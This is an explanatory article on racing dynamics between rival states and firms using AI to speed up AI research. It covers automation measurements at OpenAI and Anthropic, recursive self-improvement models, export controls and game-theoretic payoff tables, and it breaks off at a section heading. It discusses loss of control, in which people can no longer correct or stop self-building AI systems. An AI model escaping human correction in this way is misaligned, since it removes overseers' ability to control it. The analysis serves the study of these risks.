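# Racing dynamics and safety investment when rival states use AI to accelerate AI research

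## AI that speeds up AI research, and who is competing for it

Racing dynamics are the pressures that lead competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whether companies or states, to work faster and spend less on safety than they would without rivals. Arms programmes and patent races create similar pressures, but AI differs in that it can help build its own successor. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into the next generation of systems. The state or company with the best systems therefore also has the best tools for building better ones, and may pull further ahead. That prospect makes a lead more valuable and gives followers more reason to hurry. How plausible it is depends partly on how much of the research AI systems do.

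### Who does which part of the work

The AI systems that speed up AI research are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write prose or code. Developers turn them into *agents* by letting them run commands, read the results and carry on, sometimes for hours, without a person typing the next instruction. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in detail what agents do at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It sorts their output into six phases of research that the institute Epoch AI proposed: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Code dominated the output in January 2026. By August the agents were producing more in every category, with marked growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning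 was still a minimal fraction of the total. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small trial of AI doing AI research. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so from that one prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a series of changes. The resulting model was poor, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The trial shows that an AI system can carry out many of the steps in training and improving a model unaided, but not that it can think of new ones. Conitzer has only scattered examples of AI systems producing new ideas, including one he saw in mechanism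 design, a branch of economic theory. He adds that researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea just by trying many things, which AI agents can do in bulk.

People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Over six months, more than half of the AI agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Human attention seems to be in short supply at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, too. Its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to instruct them or approve something, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of interactive sessions that staff devote to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

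### Speed-up, self-improvement, explosion

*AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster AI research goes with that help than without it. A laboratory can automate much of its work and still get only a modest speed-up. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that agents cannot do, and agents make the coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 days now takes 55: 5 for coding and 50 for everything else. That is a speed-up of about 1.8, and even instantaneous coding would raise it only to 2.

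Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, has used similar reasoning to argue that a jump in the amount of code a laboratory writes does not necessarily produce an equal jump in research, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The limit is less strict if researchers can substitute abundant code for scarce judgement, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard and picking one. How far they can do so is an open empirical question.

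*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which each AI system helps to build a better successor, with shrinking human input. This definition is vague about how much human input remains. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group to list the conditions under which starting such a loop would be acceptable, and the group soon found that it had to agree on what counted as one. If the term covers any process in which AI does some steps and people do the rest, the loop is already running. If AI did everything except buy the hardware, and people approved each step, their approval might mean little because they might not understand what they were approving. Most writers reserve *full* for a system that builds its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point. It describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets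 of code, to agents that wrote whole files, to present agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and it puts "closing the loop" at an unspecified future date.

Recursive self-improvement becomes an *intelligence explosion* only if the improvements come faster and faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. But a laboratory with no human staff could keep improving its systems while slowing down, if each new system took twice as long to build as the one before. Much therefore depends on whether the loop amplifies itself, which the next section discusses. Conitzer allows that the process may fizzle out. If it does not, he can imagine anything from a far stronger version of present software to machines whose concepts people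 could not follow, and he doubts that anyone has worked out which to expect. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that an explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out beforehand.

### How far automation has gone

Outsiders know little beyond what the laboratories choose to tell them. CSET says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and the companies also design the metrics.

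In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that grades each piece of research work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used internal records, such as Slack messages, to conclude that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached a level at which AI collaborates or leads, and none had reached AL5. The index does not measure how long work takes, so it does not show how much AI speeds up research, and the tasks that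 Claude leads may not have been causing delays.

OpenAI set itself the target of building an "automated research intern", and announced on 6 September that it had one. Under human direction, the system completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had done fewer hours of work than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI acknowledges that figures of this type are easy to gather and hard to interpret.

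The best outside check covers only Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining data that Anthropic shared, including test scores of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on a composite index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At the earlier pace, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

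METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that AI made research roughly 1.6 times as fast. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be about 1.2, and 1.9 divided by 1.2 is roughly 1.6. This estimate leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, which would raise it.

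The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, while many research tasks have none. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His reason is a respectable one, but it means that competition keeps the public from checking how fast the competitors are moving.

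Staff impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Part of that gap comes from the bottleneck effect in the coding example above, and part may come from overestimation. METR (2026) had objected in May to Anthropic's use of a similar survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers from people about their own productivity.

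Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' abilities, sets a formal threshold for the acceleration of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the definition. The pace of progress must double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, which is different from doubling each researcher's output. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed that judgement with access to the private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section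 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a prospectus for its share listing that it had met the threshold. This supersedes the August finding, but the company based it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner sees a case for relying on expectations, because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over. However, Anthropic's forecasts are not public. A doubled pace also falls short of full recursive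 self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that present AI cannot build its own successor alone but may be able to in the near future, according to a partisan repost, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The competitors

In March 2026, four American laboratories led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers from two of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba, with 1,449, and DeepSeek, with 1,424, were close behind. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which is also used in chess, the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba means that voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 58 times in 100. The leaderboard measures which answers users prefer, so it is weak evidence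 about who can automate research, particularly as laboratories keep their strongest models in-house for months. Some start-ups, including Recursive, also pursue AI self-improvement as their main business.

Google employee Logan Kilpatrick has talked about AI self-improvement too, saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of it.

Chinese developers have stated the same aim. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of the electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March that she expected "self-evolution" to be the most important trend in AI over the coming year, and that a workable path to it had begun to appear. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that major policymakers and investors filled the room. Chow attributes the aim's appeal in both China and the US to the belief that the first country or company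 to achieve it would permanently leave its competitors behind. A speech to investors is weak evidence of how much progress Xiaomi has made.

The American and Chinese governments are also part of the competition. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged American laboratories to police themselves on safety, and Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown that several of their chief executives made in September. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, which makes it a competitor as well as a domestic regulator. The Chinese state supports its developers with forums, funds and policy, and regulates what they may offer the public.

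### A race of firms and a race of states

Companies compete inside states, and states compete largely through their companies, so the two races are easy to confuse, but companies and governments want different things. A laboratory wants customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for restraint, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. A firm that comes second can still do good business. A government worries about its security, and at the extreme about a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. If coming first brings that advantage, coming second looks much worse for a state than for a company.

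Firms in one country are also subject to the same government. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build the next one. Such a law would bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so no American laboratory would need to fear that another was using the wait to overtake it. But the law would not bind Chinese firms such as Alibaba, a point Freedom Bunker makes by remarking sarcastically that China will surely do the same. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so a limit on both has to rest on an agreement that each can verify, or on each country's ability to retaliate if the other cheats.

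States can keep more secret than companies can. Companies hide a good deal, but they sell products that rivals can test, lose staff to one another and must comply with securities law. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's threshold decision; it became public because a company that sells shares has to tell buyers about its risks. A state can classify a whole programme and imprison people who talk about it, leaving its rival to guess from intelligence reports. States can also use force. A company that wrecked a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime, whereas governments have spies, cyber units and missiles, and a state that is falling behind may consider stopping the leader as well as catching up.

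### Terms from safety research and game theory

*Safety investment* is the money, computing power, staff and time that go into making AI systems controllable and secure rather than more capable. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development. The figure doesn't include staff or time, and a small share of a very large budget can still support a lot of work.

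*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. It can happen without a revolt. For example, Anthropic warns investors that AI may come to do so much of the company's work that no group of people can understand the processes well enough to control them.

*Hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year, and so does 2% a month over six months. The total risk therefore depends on both the level of hazard and how long it lasts.

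An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each competitor, in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for all of them, and there can be more than one. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that serves a competitor best whatever the others do. Racing is dominant for a laboratory if it does better by racing whether its rival races or holds back. In that case, the rival's promises cannot change the laboratory's decision. If the laboratory would rather hold back once it knew its rival was holding back, racing is not dominant, and credible information about the rival becomes very valuable.

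## Whether a research lead grows or closes

A lead in AI research is worth more if it grows than if rivals soon close it. One can measure a lead in time or in capability. Once AI systems speed up the research, a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability.

### Calendar lag and capability gap

*Calendar lag* is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. The *capability gap* is the difference between their capabilities at a given moment. It can be measured in research-months, where one research-month is the progress made in a month of research at the unaided human pace. While everyone works at that pace, the two measures give the same number, so a follower four months behind is also four research-months behind.

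Now suppose that research triples in speed once a laboratory's systems reach some threshold. The leader crosses it first and makes three research-months of progress in every calendar month. The follower, still working at the old pace, reaches the threshold four months later, when the leader is 12 research-months ahead. The research gap has tripled, but the calendar lag is still four months, because the follower now also works at triple speed and needs four months to reach the leader's current position.

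| Months since the leader crossed | Leader's distance past the threshold | Follower's distance past the threshold | Capability gap (research-months) | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The research gap equals the calendar lag multiplied by the leader's average pace during the lag, so a four-month lag with a tenfold speed-up would be a gap of 40 research-months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research in which estimates of the possible speed-up ranged from twofold to twentyfold, which would make the gap 8 to 80 research-months. METR tentatively estimates a speed-up of about 1.6 times for Anthropic, which would make it about six and a half.

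The arithmetic holds only if the follower progresses exactly as the leader did, but later. Several things can prevent this. For example, if the follower has fewer chips and its research only doubles in speed at the threshold, it takes six months to do the 12 research-months of work that the leader did in four. Its lag grows from four months to six, and to eight after another 12 research-months of work.

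Help from the leader can shorten the follower's lag. Suppose the leader starts selling access to its system one month after crossing, and the follower gets the full speed-up from it. The follower then covers its last three research-months in one month and crosses two months after the leader instead of four. Even so, the gap at that moment is six research-months, up from four at the start. A leader can also run into a ceiling, in which case the follower arrives four months late and the gap closes completely. The leader may also slow down on purpose to work on safety.

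### Progress that amplifies itself

In the example, the pace jumps once and then stays at the new level. If the pace kept rising, a constant lag would mean an ever larger gap. Whether it keeps rising depends on whether progress is *self-amplifying*, meaning that each gain in research ability yields more than enough further gain to offset the growing difficulty of research.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this condition as a reproduction number, much like the number epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

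R = (share of gain transmitted × recursive gain) ÷ growing difficulty

The recursive gain is how strongly a small improvement in AI research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Usually only a share of that gain gets through, because AI-written code can fail its tests, wait for a human reviewer or never make it into the next system. The gain that gets through is then divided by the rate at which further improvements become harder to find. If the result is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

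One of Burtsev's scenarios shows how R can rise and fall. He sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the present research paradigm at 1, with a recursive gain of 3 throughout. At the start, half the gain gets through and the difficulty term is 2, so R is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75. At a capability of 0.2, about 88% gets through and the difficulty term is 2.5, so R is about 1.06. At 0.5, nearly all of the gain gets through, but the difficulty term has reached 4, so R is back to about 0.75 and self-amplification has ended without anyone intervening. A scientific breakthrough that raised the limit could restart it.

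Fast progress is not necessarily self-amplifying. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computers makes discoveries twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, and in Burtsev's simplest model the two effects cancel in the ratio. Conversely, a laboratory with R barely above 1 may accelerate so gradually that nobody notices. The slope of a benchmark chart therefore can't show whether progress is self-amplifying, and neither can METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace.

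Delay limits the speed of amplification. An improvement doesn't help with further research until it is part of a working system, and adding researchers doesn't remove that delay. The effect of an initial gain can therefore grow by a factor of at most R per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, it can at most double every six months. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

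Burtsev runs the model to two capability thresholds. The lower one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across economically or scientifically relevant tasks, and the higher one is for systems far beyond that. He sets the model so that, without feedback, the first threshold is reached after 24 years, in line with expert surveys, and the second after 96. A recursive gain of 3 shortens these times to 12.9 and 24.7 years. A gain of 15 shortens them to 4.5 and 4.95 years, less than half a year apart. At that gain, a rival four months behind would reach the first threshold when the leader was most of the way to the second. Without feedback, the same lag would hardly matter because the thresholds are 72 years apart.

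Feedback too weak to amplify itself still has a large effect in this model. With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but the second threshold comes about 22 years sooner. All the parameters are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. No measurement yet precisely establishes the recursive gain or the rate at which research gets harder.

### Rivals that speed each other up

Competitors read each other's papers, use the same software and hire from the same labour market. Progress that passes between them in these ways, or through copying and theft, is called *spillover*. One version of Burtsev's model includes several competitors, each of which has its own reproduction number and gains something from the others' advances.

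In the simplest case, the two blocs are equal. Suppose that each unit of improvement in one bloc leads to 0.8 further units there (a reproduction number of 0.8) and 0.35 units in the other. If both blocs improve by one unit, each then gains 1.15 units. Because this is more than 1, their joint progress amplifies itself, although neither bloc's progress would do so alone.

Burtsev compares three networks of three competitors each:

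| Network | Research effort (1 = reference level) | Feedback delay (years) | First threshold (years) | Second threshold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 |

The closed laboratories share little with each other, and the leader on its own has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the open ecosystem, nobody reaches 1 on their own, but everyone shares a great deal. The global network consists of rival blocs that try harder, share less and learn from each other more slowly. Each bloc is below 1, but their combined reproduction number is about 1.15. The blocs reach the first threshold soonest, but the open ecosystem takes only 2.8 years to get from the first threshold to the second, compared with almost 4.5 for the blocs.

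The order of the three dates is weak evidence about real rivalries. The parameters are illustrative, and effort, delay and sharing all change at once from one network to the next, so the comparison doesn't show which of them explains the order. The more robust result is that rivals can jointly reach self-amplifying progress that neither would reach alone. This requires each to learn from the other. If the follower copies the leader and the leader learns nothing in return, the joint number in the two-bloc example falls back to 0.8. One-way copying helps the follower catch up without making the pair's progress self-amplifying.

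### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to put measured numbers into a similar condition for when AI systems could make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in a result when its cause changes by 1%. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticities around that loop multiply to more than 1, after an adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

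Two of the three links have rough estimates. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year, while research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research effort is about 1. Capability responds to better algorithms with an elasticity of about 6.5 when measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

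The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded, if spread evenly over the 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But spreading the gain evenly across the points hides any recent rise, and they expect that later points have been worth more than earlier ones. An average of 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Some Anthropic staff now claim gains of about that size, but such impressions are a poor measure of research progress.

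In a note for METR (2026), two members of the group call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but find the evidence for each not overwhelming and conclude that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that about 1.7 times would be enough. Both estimates put the present loop below the threshold, but a few more generations of models might close the smaller gap, so a government that believed the lower estimate would have more reason to worry about falling behind soon.

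Newer evidence has weakened part of the sceptical case. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The next month, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, though from mostly private data. His other arguments hold up better: agents still automate only short pieces of research, and each further advance requires more computing power and money than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also make the second argument. Several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. They were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

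Even if the loop is above the threshold, the leader might not get far ahead. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that several well-known researchers think agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, each new agent brings a burst of gains that stops when the easy improvements run out, and a follower that builds a similar agent a few months later can make much the same gains. Some improvements also have hard limits. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

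The loop could also be strong in some fields and weak in others. AI systems can improve more easily at programming, mathematics and parts of AI research because work in these fields is easy to check automatically. A leader might pull far ahead in these fields and stay close to its rivals in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. A government worried about a decisive advantage would need to know which fields its rival leads in, because a large lead in programming might give an advantage in cyber operations without giving one in military planning.

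### How explosive the growth could get

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that AI capability can't become infinite by any date if each cycle of AI improving AI takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvement per cycle. He calls the length of a cycle the *generation time*. In many economic models, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date, but this result depends on treating the feedback loop as continuous.

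An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows what would have to happen instead. AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years. But training a large model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that all such delays can shrink towards zero. He sketches a more plausible course, in which growth speeds up while AI systems take over the work, settles into a fast but steady exponential, and finally levels off.

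The size of a lead would depend on whether growth is speeding up, steady or levelling off. While growth is speeding up, a follower that stays a fixed time behind faces a widening gap in capability. When growth is steady, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. A leader four months ahead is about 26% more capable if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Once growth levels off, the follower catches up. The gap therefore doesn't grow without limit, but the middle phases could still be dangerous. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would pack ten years of progress into one, and he lists a greater chance of a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers.

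Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because later changes can make up for weak growth now or cancel strong growth. An elasticity below 1 today is therefore only limited evidence against an explosion. This applies equally to Naam's estimate and to that of Cunningham and colleagues.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects more broadly to the growth assumptions. He argues that believers in an intelligence explosion expect AI to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than they have offered. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points to a 1960 model of world population that fitted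 the data of its time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

His main positive reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies kept adding money and people. AI systems that do research add to the supply of researchers, so the chip industry's history shows how quickly research can get harder, but not whether AI could add research effort fast enough to overcome this.

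A rival also has reason to fear accelerations far smaller than the intelligence explosion Thorstad argues against. If the pace of research tripled and then stopped rising, that would not be an intelligence explosion in his sense, but it would still turn a gap of four research-months into one of 12.

### Chips and export controls

A leader with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A laboratory short of chips therefore makes fewer discoveries as well as smaller models. Automation increases this disadvantage, because a country with a quarter of its rival's chips could once hire just as many human researchers but can't run as many AI researchers. A lead in products can also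 turn into a lead in computing power, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

Published growth rates allow a rough estimate of how far a chip shortage sets a developer back. The computing power used in training has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it go about three times as far, for a combined growth of about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a hypothetical developer with the leader's algorithms but only a quarter of its computing power would be a little under seven months behind, the time it takes to grow fourfold. This estimate leaves out experiments, so it understates the lag of a developer that has to find its own algorithms.

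American export controls on advanced chips, in force since 2022, are meant to protect this advantage, and may also reduce what a follower gains from spillover. Hans Gundlach and others, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency times computing power, so a developer with 10 units of each has a capability of 100, and if it steals algorithms four times as good it has 400. In a deliberately extreme alternative, better algorithms help only as far as the developer has the computing power to exploit them. The same theft then leaves it at 100, while a leader with 40 units of each has 1,600. The real effect is probably somewhere between these two models.

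A chip shortage may also take effect late. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a developer with eight times the computing power needed for the first threshold never runs short before the second. A developer with only twice that requirement reaches the first threshold on time but slows down before the second. A country under export controls could similarly seem to keep up, then fall behind just as the most capable systems arrive.

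China can respond by making better chips itself, but that takes longer than improving software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip designs, and chip production respectively. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. If software alone can drive rapid progress, whoever leads in software when that progress begins has the advantage, and new factories would come too late to help a follower. If software progress stalls for lack of chips, manufacturing capacity matters more, and a country that has spent years building factories could catch up.

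### Secrecy, copying and the measured lag

A laboratory can protect its lead by publishing less and by using its best models internally before releasing them. Its own researchers get the speed-up early, and rivals have nothing to test or copy until release. Internal use also distorts comparisons, because most measurements of lag count from one public release to another. If a follower's newest model matches one that the leader released seven months ago, and the leader had used it internally for three months before that, the real lag is ten months, provided that the follower releases its own models at once.

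Publication and open models help followers catch up. Anyone can download and run an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Followers can build on that finished system, whereas they still have to make a paper's idea work. They can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, but it works only after the rival has made its model available to users, and it does little to help followers surpass the model they copy.

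Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open models were about three months behind the best model of any kind. The lag for open models is shorter partly because some of the strongest open models of that period came from Meta, an American company. Both estimates use benchmark scores of released models, so they don't account for models the laboratories kept in-house.

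These numbers don't show how much the export controls have achieved, because the series on Chinese models begins after the controls did and there is no earlier lag for comparison. A steady lag could mean that the controls hold China back by several months, or that spillover returns Chinese developers to about the same distance behind the frontier each time it moves.

The averages also come almost entirely from before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If a Chinese developer is still seven months behind, and Anthropic has worked at 1.9 times its earlier pace throughout those months, the gap is now about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace, although the calendar lag hasn't changed. Spillover would have to get faster to keep the gap from growing. In the opening example, where research triples in speed, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to about 40 days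 to keep the gap at four research-months. Distillation might be too slow, since the follower has to wait for a release and then train its own model. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would close the gap in finished systems at once, but would still need the chips to run it and the skill to build the next one.

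## Is starting first a prisoner's dilemma?

A state that expects a lead in automated research to grow has a reason to start before its rival, but it also has a reason not to start at all, because people may lose control of AI systems that build their own successors. Suppose two states must each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to start a largely automated research loop or hold back. A common view is that both will start even if both would prefer that neither did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable, because each side could easily break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and replies that, under plausible assumptions, the two sides are playing a different game from the prisoner's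 dilemma.

### Three possible games

Which game the two states are playing depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, it starts alone, its rival starts alone, or both start.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as starting alone, neither starting, both starting, and only its rival starting. Starting is then a dominant strategy, so both states start, even though both would prefer that neither did.

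In a *stag hunt*, each state likes mutual restraint best, but would rather start than hold back if its rival starts. Each does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both start. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone.

Holding back is *dominant* if a state does better by holding back whether or not its rival starts. In that case, the rival's starting gives the state no reason to start too.

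### A worked example

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If both start, each is equally likely to win, so a race without a catastrophe is worth 0 to each on average.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state starts and 8% if both do. A state that starts alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, which comes to 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If it holds back while its rival starts, it gets −9.5 − 5 = −14.5. If both start, each gets (0.92 × 0) − 8 = −8. The same sums at higher risks give the other two rows of this table:

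| Chance of catastrophe (one starts / both start) | Both hold back | Start alone | Hold back while the rival starts | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 |
| 15% / 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 |
| 30% / 50% | 0 | −23 | −37 | −50 |

At 5% and 8%, a state that starts gets 4.5 rather than 0 if its rival holds back, and −8 rather than −14.5 if its rival starts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states start and each ends up 8 points worse off than if neither had. At 15% and 20%, a state is worse off starting if its rival holds back, but if its rival starts, it gets −20 by starting too and −23.5 by holding back, so the game is a stag hunt. At 30% and 50%, holding back is dominant, since even if its rival has started, a state gets −37 by holding back and −50 by starting.

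### Beliefs that change the game

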